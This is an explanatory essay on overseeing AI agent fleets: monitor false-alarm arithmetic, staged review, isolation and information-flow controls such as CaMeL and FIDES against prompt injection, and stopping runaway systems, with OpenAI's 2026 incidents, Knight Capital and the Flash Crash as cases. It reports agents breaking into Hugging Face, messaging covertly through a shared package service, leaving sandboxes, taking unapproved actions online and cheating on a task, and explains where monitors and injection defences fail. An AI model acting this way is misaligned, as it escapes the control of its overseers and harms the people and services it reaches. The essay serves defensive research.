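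This monitor misses whatever the model does not write down. In Ashery and colleagues' guessing game, for example, the agents' bias towards M could have affected their choices without the agents mentioning it. The method doesn't work for the warehouse robots, which write nothing, or for a bought model whose supplier withholds the reasoning. What an agent writes can also be honest but mistaken. The agent that mistook another agent's GO for permission wrote that authorisation had arrived, and a monitor that accepted this statement would have classed the action as authorised.

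### Nine true alarms among a thousand

A monitor for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even if it is accurate. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. It then produces 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

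hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor described above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every harmful action | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Its false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 actions a day are harmful | 900 | 990 | 48% |

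A lower false-alarm rate would change the reviewers' work far more than perfect detection, which would hardly affect it. The last row shows the same monitor during an outbreak of bad behaviour, when daily alarms rise from about 1,009 to 1,890. That increase is itself a warning, even before anyone reads the alarms.

Reading 1,009 alarms at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in a working day. The readers also tire. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports Kowalkiewicz's observation that after about twenty requests for approval, people simply approve.

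Operators can get around this arithmetic by watching for events that have almost no innocent explanation. For example, they can leave a decoy password where no legitimate task requires it, and treat any use of it as suspicious. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. They produce few false alarms, but they detect only agents that come across them.

### Review in stages

The usual response to too many alarms is staged review. A fast monitor checks every action, a slower and more capable one examines the flagged actions, and people read the alarms that remain. Suppose the second monitor looks at an agent's whole history and keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms but only 2 per cent of the false ones. People then receive about 8 true alarms and 20 false ones, which they can read in under an hour and a half, but the company now catches about 8 of the 10 harmful actions instead of 9.

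The 2 per cent figure assumes that the second monitor makes different mistakes from the first. If both are versions of the same model, the second may flag the same harmless actions. If it passed on 40 per cent of the false alarms, people would have to read about 400 a day. Giving the second monitor different evidence, such as server logs instead of the agent's text, makes shared mistakes less likely.

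Staged review also takes time, so it suits actions that somebody can reverse. A monitor can check risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which another model first examines each action that needs elevated permissions and can either block it or ask the user. The monitor then works as an action limit, so a false alarm delays the user as well as taking up a reviewer's time.

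Software can also decide which case a person should see first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot people chose to help in small fleets, built a model of those choices and used it to pick the robot most in need of help in larger fleets. Their robots worked in separate environments, whereas in the warehouse the robot that most needs help may be stuck because of nineteen others, and moving it by hand would not clear the jam.

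Sampling the actions a monitor does not flag is a poor way to find rare misses. In the example above, the first monitor misses one harmful action among roughly 99,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who samples 1,000 of them has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Inserting known harmful test actions works better. If the operator inserts 100 and the monitor flags 90, its true detection rate for actions of that kind is probably between 84 and 96 per cent. The operator can use the same test to check whether the human reviewers are still reading.

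Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power and a growing amount of labour, even when agents do part of the work. Techzine reports that OpenAI has set aside 20 per cent of its computing power for training and evaluation to monitor its models. According to Anthropic figures cited by Neely, the share of the company's agent sessions spent managing and checking other agents' work rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months.

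### Two hundred agents under the limit

Suppose each of 200 agents may send two messages a minute to a shared service, and a monitor on each agent raises an alarm above that rate. If every agent stays just under the limit, the service receives almost 400 messages a minute. If it can process only 300, the backlog approaches 6,000 messages after an hour without any monitor raising an alarm. The combined traffic of OpenAI's agents brought down an internal service late on 4 July 2026, but the alert that led the company to open a security incident came only the next day.

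The operator therefore also needs group-level indicators, which measure all the agents together. The simplest is total traffic, which can reveal changes too small to notice in any single agent. Suppose each of the 200 agents sends 60 messages an hour on average. If the messages come at random, an agent's hourly count typically varies by about 8, and the total of 12,000 by about 110.

| Change | In one agent's count | In the total |
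|---|---|---|
| Every agent sends 10% more | 6 extra, within normal variation | 1,200 extra, 11 times the normal variation |
| One agent sends twice as many | 60 extra, 8 times the normal variation | 60 extra, within normal variation |

The operator needs to monitor both the individual agents and the total, because a monitor on each agent would miss the first change and a monitor on the total would miss the second. The size of the swings in the total can also help the operator detect agents acting in step. If all 200 agents sent their messages in step, the total would still average 12,000, but it would typically vary by about 1,550 instead of 110. Agents can also act in step for ordinary reasons, such as all starting work at nine, so the operator has to know how much the total varies on a normal morning.

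Another indicator is which agents read what other agents have written. Agents meant to work alone should have no such links, so even one agent reading a single file written by another justifies an alarm. On 8 July, this indicator would have risen from zero to more than 50 connected agents within a few hours. Links are normal in teams that are meant to cooperate, so there the operator has to look for unusual ones. The entropy measure can also serve as an indicator.

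When OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would have missed this increase. This supports the layered design that Frost and Nieße recommend.

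When the agents belong to several companies, no single operator can see their total activity, but the owner of a service they all use can. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference, therefore treats monitoring the wider AI "ecosystem" separately from monitoring a single system.

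### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the July tests, although they already covered many training runs of its most advanced models and a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. The tests also ran without auto-review and without the safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Wanting to measure the models' full ability explains why OpenAI left out the classifiers, but not why it left out a monitor that only raises alarms.

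OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been about nine days before the alert of 19 July. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested.

These results probably overstate how well the monitor works. After the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) specifically for the kinds of behaviour that the investigation had uncovered. No monitor running in July could have been tuned this way, and the next incident may involve behaviour that nobody has tuned a monitor to detect. The estimate also covers only detection, not false alarms. A monitor that paged the team every hour would have given the same early warning, but the team would soon have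 stopped paying attention.

An early page helps only if the people who receive it act on it. The staff who traced the alert of 27 June to a message board let the test continue. In response, OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will stop some harmless work. If a monitor produces ten severe but false alerts a day and staff can clear eight of them in time, they will pause two harmless runs a day.

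OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) or evaluations. For models of the stronger Astra class, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. The company aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. Until then, weaker models can still run without such a monitor, and they can also take part in a group.

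The company is also adding monitors that do not depend on written reasoning, so they may detect behaviour even if a warning in the reasoning is missed. They cover user accounts, networks and administrative systems across its research computers, and include checks on traffic volume. Automated tests regularly assess whether the controls work.

### How many agents one person can follow

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that a human can stay "in the loop" only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He gives no data for the number. It is plausible if supervision means reading everything, because one person spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files of July 2026 would need 194 hours.

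Robotics researchers have studied the same question under the name of fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the standard formula:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

NT is the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls too low, and IT is the time the operator needs to deal with it. If a robot can work alone for 70 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 8. Earlier studies found that one operator can command 8 to 12 robots, which is close to Davenport's figure. In one of them, a simulated search, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about 8. That study suggested that this might depend on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found tasks for large swarms of simple robots where the benefit did not level off.

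By the same formula, the fan-out rises to 61 if the robot can work alone for ten minutes. Commanding robots in groups also raises it, because one instruction then reaches many robots. In November 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA held an exercise in a mock town, where a single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of ground robots and drones. The commander chose tactics, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable robots nearby. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They estimated the commander's workload 12,181 times and found overload in 3.2 per cent of cases. They studied only two commanders, both trained on the system.

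Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, relies on long neglect times. About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants respond when a car requests information rather than watching it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. If every car were on the road and each request took one minute, a car would have to operate without help for 42 minutes on average between requests. Senator Markey's office, which questioned Waymo and six other companies in 2026, argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when the car has no human driver as a backup.

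No single number holds for all swarms, and sudden growth may matter as much as size. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight at once, people did worse than when they had already been watching a swarm of the larger size. After small reductions, they still found the task more tiring than the smaller number would explain. Spotting a missing drone is much simpler than judging an agent's conduct, but an operator whose group grows from one agent to 50 in an evening would face a far bigger jump.

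Supervision also weakens over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They say that developers tell users to check what agents do but give them almost no tools for it, and that long use of automation erodes the skills that checking requires. They want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. Barrett and colleagues list a "passive" form of loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though no system has resisted them.

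Davenport's limit is therefore too low for machines that work reliably between requests for help or that a person can command in groups, but it is more convincing for agents like those of July 2026. The robots in the DARPA exercise used tactics that engineers had prepared, so the commander knew what each instruction would do, whereas OpenAI's agents devised their own methods. A Waymo car requests help when it is unsure, but none of the agents on the message board alerted OpenAI's staff. An operator with 1,200 such agents cannot wait for them to ask for help and has to rely on automatic monitors to select the few that a person should check.

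## Limits on data entering and leaving

Monitors can measure much of what they need on the connections that carry messages, files and requests between systems. Operators can also use these connections to control components that accept no commands, by blocking, delaying or checking the traffic. For example, an operator can't retrain a purchased vision module, but can decide which computers send it images and which receive its results.

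Incoming data can redirect a system. A false travel time sends a warehouse robot down the wrong aisle, and a sentence in an email can give a language-model agent a new task. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides such instructions in text that the agent reads while working for someone else. Outside data may also end up in the next round of training.

Nearly everything a software agent does outside its own computer begins with a message it sends, such as an order, a payment or a request to delete a file. Systems that can read and write the same data store can also pass messages through it, even if their designers meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared software package service to exchange messages.

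### The flows of the warehouse fleet

Before restricting anything, the operator has to list what enters and leaves. Suppose a control room across town watches the warehouse at night.

| Flow | Direction | Purpose | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | In | Say which bins to fetch | A fake order sends goods to a thief |
| Software updates | In | Repair faults | A forged update changes all twenty robots |
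| Maps and aisle settings | In | Show which aisles are open | A wrong map leads robots to the fire exit |
| Stop command | In | Halts the fleet at night | An outsider halts the fleet |
| Positions and battery levels | Out | Let the control room watch | A burglar learns when the floor is quiet |
| Logs with camera images | Out | Help the manufacturer find faults | Outsiders see employees' faces and customers' addresses |

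The robots' messages to one another are not on this list because those messages never leave the floor, so a restriction at the edge of the warehouse does not affect them.

The logs go to a server where the manufacturer collects data from many customers. If the robots can only write to that server, it does not connect them to other customers' robots. If they can also read from it, perhaps to get travel times from similar buildings, a wrong estimate in one warehouse can spread to another, and the two fleets have become one system though nobody meant to connect them.

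### From an air gap to a content filter

The strictest restriction is an air gap, or physical separation, with no network connection at all. Security experts interviewed by Alspach (2026) in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* think that tests of the models with the strongest hacking skills may need one. An air gap blocks remote commands and leaks over the network, but people still carry data across it on memory sticks and laptops. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably reached the computers of an Iranian uranium plant that way. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that outsiders do sometimes breach air-gapped systems. An air gap also doesn't restrict what happens inside it, so the twenty robots can still jam and a thousand agents on one isolated network can still exchange messages.

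A one-way gateway lets data travel in one direction only. In a typical design, a glass fibre runs from a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other, so no data can come back, whatever the software does. With a gateway pointing outwards, the warehouse can send its logs to the manufacturer, but nobody can use that connection to send the robots a command. The gateway does not check what the logs contain, so the customers' addresses in them leave too. A gateway pointing inwards keeps all data from leaving but lets in a forged update.

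The receiver can't confirm that a file has arrived, so the sender may transmit everything several times. If one packet in 100 is lost at random, sending each packet three times cuts the loss to one in a million. An operator who needs to send data in both directions can install two gateways, but together they act as an ordinary two-way link unless each accepts only one kind of file.

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, is more flexible. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, which may communicate only over defined links called conduits. Suppose the warehouse has 20 robots, 10 chargers, 9 office computers and one support connection to the manufacturer. If each of these 40 devices can contact the other 39, there are 1,560 possible one-way connections. With one zone for each kind of device, there are only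 12 one-way links between zones, and the fleet may need just five. Blocking the other seven can, for example, prevent an infected office computer from switching off the chargers. The computer can still send the robots false orders, because the fleet needs that link. A faulty robot can also still mislead the other 19, because they share a zone.

A list of permitted destinations is an even looser limit. The list might let an agent contact the company's mail server and two suppliers' websites, while a firewall blocks everything else. It is useless if the agent has a route around the firewall. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an internet connection that its testers had left open by mistake and looked up answers on GitHub instead of solving its task.

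Agents can also misuse a permitted destination. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but not if the agent has put confidential data in the address it requests. A fixed list can only allow or forbid the site, so it is either insecure or too strict. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and there was also a campaign to persuade a maintainer to give approval. None of this required breaking out of the test environment, because the agents' access was wider than their authority.

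The loosest restriction is a filter that reads the content and blocks what looks dangerous. A filter on outgoing mail might stop any message with a 16-digit card number but miss the same number written out in words. Filters on incoming text look for hidden instructions, and some developers also train the model to ignore them. Both defences help against careless attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past one combination of such defences every time and past 12 others with similar ease.

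### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may read it, whereas a filter judges a text by its wording. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976, and researchers have recently applied the method to language-model agents.

Each piece of data carries a label (t, R). Here t is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and R is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces, the result gets the label

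(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where t is "trusted" only if both t₁ and t₂ are. One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one document and Ben, Chris and Dana another, only Ben and Chris may read a summary of both.

Before each action, software outside the model compares the labels with a policy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic rules:

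1. Trusted action: only trusted data influenced the decision to act.
2. Permitted flow: everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

In the version that Kolluri and colleagues use, an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, must satisfy the first rule. An action that sends data out must satisfy at least one of the two rules. If nothing untrusted influenced the decision (the first rule), the user presumably wanted to share the data. If the recipients are allowed to read the data (the second rule), sending it reveals no secret, even if someone tricked the agent into sending it.

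Suppose an employee asks an agent to answer the morning's messages, and one of them comes from a stranger who asks for the customer file.

| Step | Trust | Who may read |
|---|---|---|
| The employee gives the task | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the stranger's message | Untrusted | The stranger and the sales team |
| The agent opens the customer file | Untrusted | The sales team |
| The agent tries to send the file to the stranger | Fails rule 1 | Fails rule 2 |

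The software blocks the email. It would let the agent send the file to a colleague in sales, who has permission to read it. It would also let the agent send the file to an outside accountant if the employee had asked for that before the agent read any outside message.

The software doesn't have to recognise the stranger's message as an attack. The same rules would have blocked the email if the stranger had only asked about opening hours and the agent had attached the customer file by mistake. But the rules are too strict. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so everything it writes after opening the customer file gets the sales team's label, and the software would block even a plain reply about opening hours.

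### Planning without reading the mail

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent into two language models to keep untrusted text away from decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines this idea with labels in a system called CaMeL. A later extension, *CaMeLoT* (2026), describes how the work is divided. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the program, stores the extracted values with their labels and checks the rules before each action.

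If the employee asks the agent to tell a customer the delivery date given in the carrier's email, the program finds the email, extracts the date, and sends it to the customer. An attacker who writes the carrier's email can make the agent send a wrong date, but can't add a step that sends out the customer file.

CaMeL's program is fixed before any model has read the email, which rules out tasks such as "do whatever is on today's list". FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a piece of data from the planning model only if reading it would change the label on the conversation. The planning model can still read the data, but then has fewer actions available. It can also send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker almost no room for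 an instruction, because it carries one bit, compared with about 470 for 100 random letters.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, plus a set of attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attacks. Agents with labels and rules carried out none, whether or not they also hid data from the planning model. Hiding the data mattered for how many ordinary tasks they could still complete:

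| Tasks completed | No protection | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Travel is the exception because the rules allow many of its actions even after the agent has read untrusted text. Labels alone therefore did not lower the travel score, but GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden data. A stronger reasoning model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 per cent. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the task was to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids.

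Reported completion rates for CaMeL differ widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a rate of 67 per cent on AgentDojo. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent). SecureClaw's own design completed 59 and let few attacks through. The adapter and the choice of model may each explain part of the gap between CaMeL's two completion rates.

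Reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) show that CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its rule checks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against CaMeL using one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks. Two other attacks succeeded without the checks because the task was to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, which returned control of the plan to the attacker.

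Long tasks are harder to plan without seeing what happens along the way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate an ordinary computer. The average program there has 41 actions and 40 branches, compared with 5 actions and 4 branches on AgentDojo, because the planning model has to plan in advance for many states the computer might be in.

### Fewer questions for a person to answer

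Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, think that such comparisons understate the value of labels, because in practice companies make a person approve each risky action by an unprotected agent. The researchers therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete with no approvals at all. Using the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24 per cent, one with labels and rules 36 per cent, and FIDES 50 per cent. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59 per cent because its planning model is given the rules and looks for plans that don't break them. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a source instead of an action. If an email lists ten jobs, the person approves the email once instead of ten separate actions.

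Asking for permission less often also helps reviewers, who tire of frequent requests. Users approve about 93 per cent of permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, according to company figures that Kim and colleagues cite.

Flowsh, a system designed by Kim and colleagues, extends labels to the command line, where a short command can start other programs and touch thousands of files. Its effects are hard to predict reliably, so Flowsh runs the command in a sealed area and records which files and websites it reads. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the command has finished. Flowsh then applies them if their labels satisfy the rules, and otherwise shows them to the user for a single decision. It has to check network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone once sent. It also stores each label with the file, so an untrusted document is still marked untrusted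 when another agent opens it a month later.

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task in office work, and 22.5 times fewer on a programming benchmark, than a permissive sandbox that requires approval for every action it can't guarantee to be safe. But it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks in office work and 9.7 points fewer on the programming benchmark. In a separate set of 19 cases without human approval, no attack succeeded.

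### Labels lost between agents

These systems protect one agent at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a group of protected agents can still be insecure. They built a team of three CaMeL agents, in which one coordinated, one searched a database and one sent messages. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applications, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

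The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text as trusted and added the email. Every agent followed its own rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the data passed between agents.

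Multi-CaMeL addresses the gap between agents by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The gap therefore exists, but it seldom affected the outcome on this benchmark. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, though less with stronger models.

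Peters-Gill and colleagues studied strict hierarchies, in which each agent takes orders from only one other. A message board has no such hierarchy, but the same principle would apply. When one of OpenAI's agents took another agent's "GO" as authorisation, it treated an untrusted message as a trusted one. Software that labelled messages from other agents as untrusted could have blocked the action that followed, but it would have had to cover the channel the agents were using, which they had made themselves.

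### What labels leave open

Rules that check data labels are only as reliable as those labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which gave them a clear baseline. But a company labelling its own data doesn't know where the next attack will come from. If it marks its internal wiki as trusted and an intruder edits one page, the rules will let the agent follow instructions on that page.

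An agent's choices can also leak information, even when the data it sends does not. Suppose an agent contacts a public website once for each unpaid bill in a confidential file. No request contains anything secret, but the website's owner can count the requests to learn how many bills are unpaid. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every public action after an agent had read anything confidential. Tallam and Miller suggest combining such requests into one, and add that response times and error messages can also leak information.

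Some harmful actions break no rule about how data may flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two such cases that remain in several independent designs. In one, the user tells the agent to pay the bill in a document, and the document is a forgery. In the other, the user asks the agent to quote a hotel review, and the review contains the attacker's text. The labels are correct in both cases, but they don't show whether a bill is genuine. Kolluri and colleagues add that labels don't detect when a model misunderstands its task, and that a user's own harmful request counts as trusted.

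Many failures in a self-organising group can happen even when every message has the right label. For example, twenty robots that send one another accurate travel times can still crowd into one aisle.

### OpenAI's network after July 2026

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the engineer Horatau (2026) describes the July incident as an ordinary failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated its agents from one another, but all of them could reach a shared component with network access. Browser developers, by contrast, assume that attackers will eventually escape a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitors to limit the damage.

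OpenAI has since changed its research systems in a similar direction. It is moving model-written code and other untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes, and has built more controls to keep risky work off the internet. OpenAI says the new network follows the principle that taking over a single workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also uses its own models to continuously run simulated attacks on these barriers.

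An engineer can check this principle on a diagram. Suppose the agents fetch software packages from a store, and the store downloads them from the internet. Anyone who takes over the store can then reach the internet, so the design fails. In a better design, a separate machine downloads approved packages and copies them to the store, which has no internet connection. Someone who takes over the store then can't reach the internet, unless both machines accept the same administrator password. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accordingly calls for independent controls for prevention, detection and limiting damage.

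The changes slowed OpenAI's research. In late August 2026, some projects were gradually resuming under the new controls while others waited for upgrades.

### The cost of cutting links

Every data flow in the warehouse table exists because somebody needs it. If staff carry updates in by hand every Monday, a repair that the manufacturer releases on Tuesday arrives six days late. A map can also go out of date when someone moves a shelf. If the robots' software fails and the manufacturer can't connect, an engineer has to travel to the site. One compromise is a support link that the operator opens on request and that closes automatically after two hours.

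Agents that write software need thousands of packages. A company can keep copies in its own store, but the security firm Rapid7 warns that the store becomes part of the security boundary when it sits between a capable agent and the internet. The company then has to keep the store up to date and protect it as carefully as its firewall.

The most serious cost concerns control itself. The stricter restrictions can cut off the night control room along with everyone else:

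| Restriction | Updates in | Logs out | Control room can watch | Control room can stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | By hand | By hand | No | No |
| One-way gateway, outwards | By hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-way gateway, inwards | Yes | By hand | No | Yes |
| Zones with controlled links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In ISO/IEC's terms, the outward gateway preserves only the first condition for controllability, the inward gateway preserves only the second, and an air gap removes both. An air-gapped fleet with nobody on site to take over is therefore in what ISO/IEC call an out of control state, even if it is perfectly contained. The same can happen in an emergency, when an operator cuts an agent's connection to stop a leak and loses the channel for the stop command. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which links must stay open.

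### Contained but not controlled

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) responds to how AI companies locked down their systems after the summer's incidents. Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what AI can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

The claim about control is convincing, since nobody can correct behaviour without knowing about it, but the claim about containment goes too far. An air gap blocks network traffic whether or not anyone is watching. The containment claim holds better for barriers that can fail, because an operator who doesn't notice the failure will keep relying on the barrier.

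Horatau advises assuming that a sandbox will fail, but limits on data flow may be enough if they hold until somebody notices the problem. An agent copying a 500-gigabyte customer database would need about 11 hours over a link that carries 100 megabits a second. If the operator limits the agent to 1 megabit a second, the copy takes 46 days, which gives a monitor that checks traffic once a day many chances to raise an alarm.

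Delay gives much less protection to small secrets. A 20-character password passes through the slower link in a fraction of a second, so the operator has to prevent passwords and keys from leaking at all. Delay also does little good if nobody uses the time to respond. In July 2026, OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

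## Stopping the system and handing back control

After somebody notices a problem, harm continues until the system has actually stopped. An intervention has four steps: a monitor or a person detects the problem, someone decides to act, the command reaches the system, and the system arrives in a safe state. If harm builds up at a steady rate r and the steps take t₁ to t₄, the total is

H = r(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)

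Suppose a jam in the warehouse delays four orders a minute. The operator notices after 6 minutes, takes 10 to decide which aisle to close, needs 1 to send the command and waits 3 for the robots to clear the aisle. By then 80 orders are late. Sending the command in half the time would prevent two of those delays, while a written rule that halves the decision time would prevent 20.

Delay does more damage when the harm spreads. Suppose one software agent corrupts a file every minute, and the number of agents doing so doubles every ten minutes. Stopping them after 50 minutes instead of an hour cuts the number of corrupted files from about 900 to about 450.

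OpenAI had a fast monitor and a slow stop on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times:

| Step | Duration |
|---|---|
| From the first successful query to the alert | About 12 minutes |
| From the alert to a staff member's acknowledgement | 3 minutes |
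| From the acknowledgement to the end of the run | Almost 2.5 hours |

The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff eventually ended it by hand. A monitor ten times as fast would have shortened the incident, which lasted about 160 minutes, by 11 minutes. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had not monitored the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because it had underestimated what the model could do.

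### Ten million dollars a minute

Financial firms can measure the cost of such delays because every trade has a time and a price. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost over $460 million because it could not stop its software. The software did not use AI. The SEC, the US securities regulator, reconstructs the day's events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

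Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending smaller orders for customer orders that other parts of Knight's system already counted as filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

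Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. It could have avoided the whole loss, because an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying the error between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen did not display the limit and was not connected to the router. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew evenly, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, and technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they restored the earlier version of the code on the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

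A limit on Knight's total exposure, connected to the router, could have stopped the orders without anyone diagnosing the fault. Knight had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some of its other trading.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike Knight's losses, which came from one firm's mistake, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved many firms whose algorithms reacted to one another. The Dow Jones index, already falling that day, plunged within minutes until it was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. It then recovered most of the sudden loss nearly as fast.

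Traders were nervous about bad economic news from Europe when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 40,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 3,600 in the next. But fast traders can raise volume without any new demand by passing the same contracts back and forth. If this brought volume to 80,000, the algorithm would sell 7,200.

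The official report of September 2010 found this kind of trading. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts with each other and with others but added only about 200 to their holdings. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that the report links the withdrawal of other traders to a loss of liquidity, meaning that sellers could no longer find buyers near the usual price. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption from futures to shares within minutes, and some shares sold for a cent.

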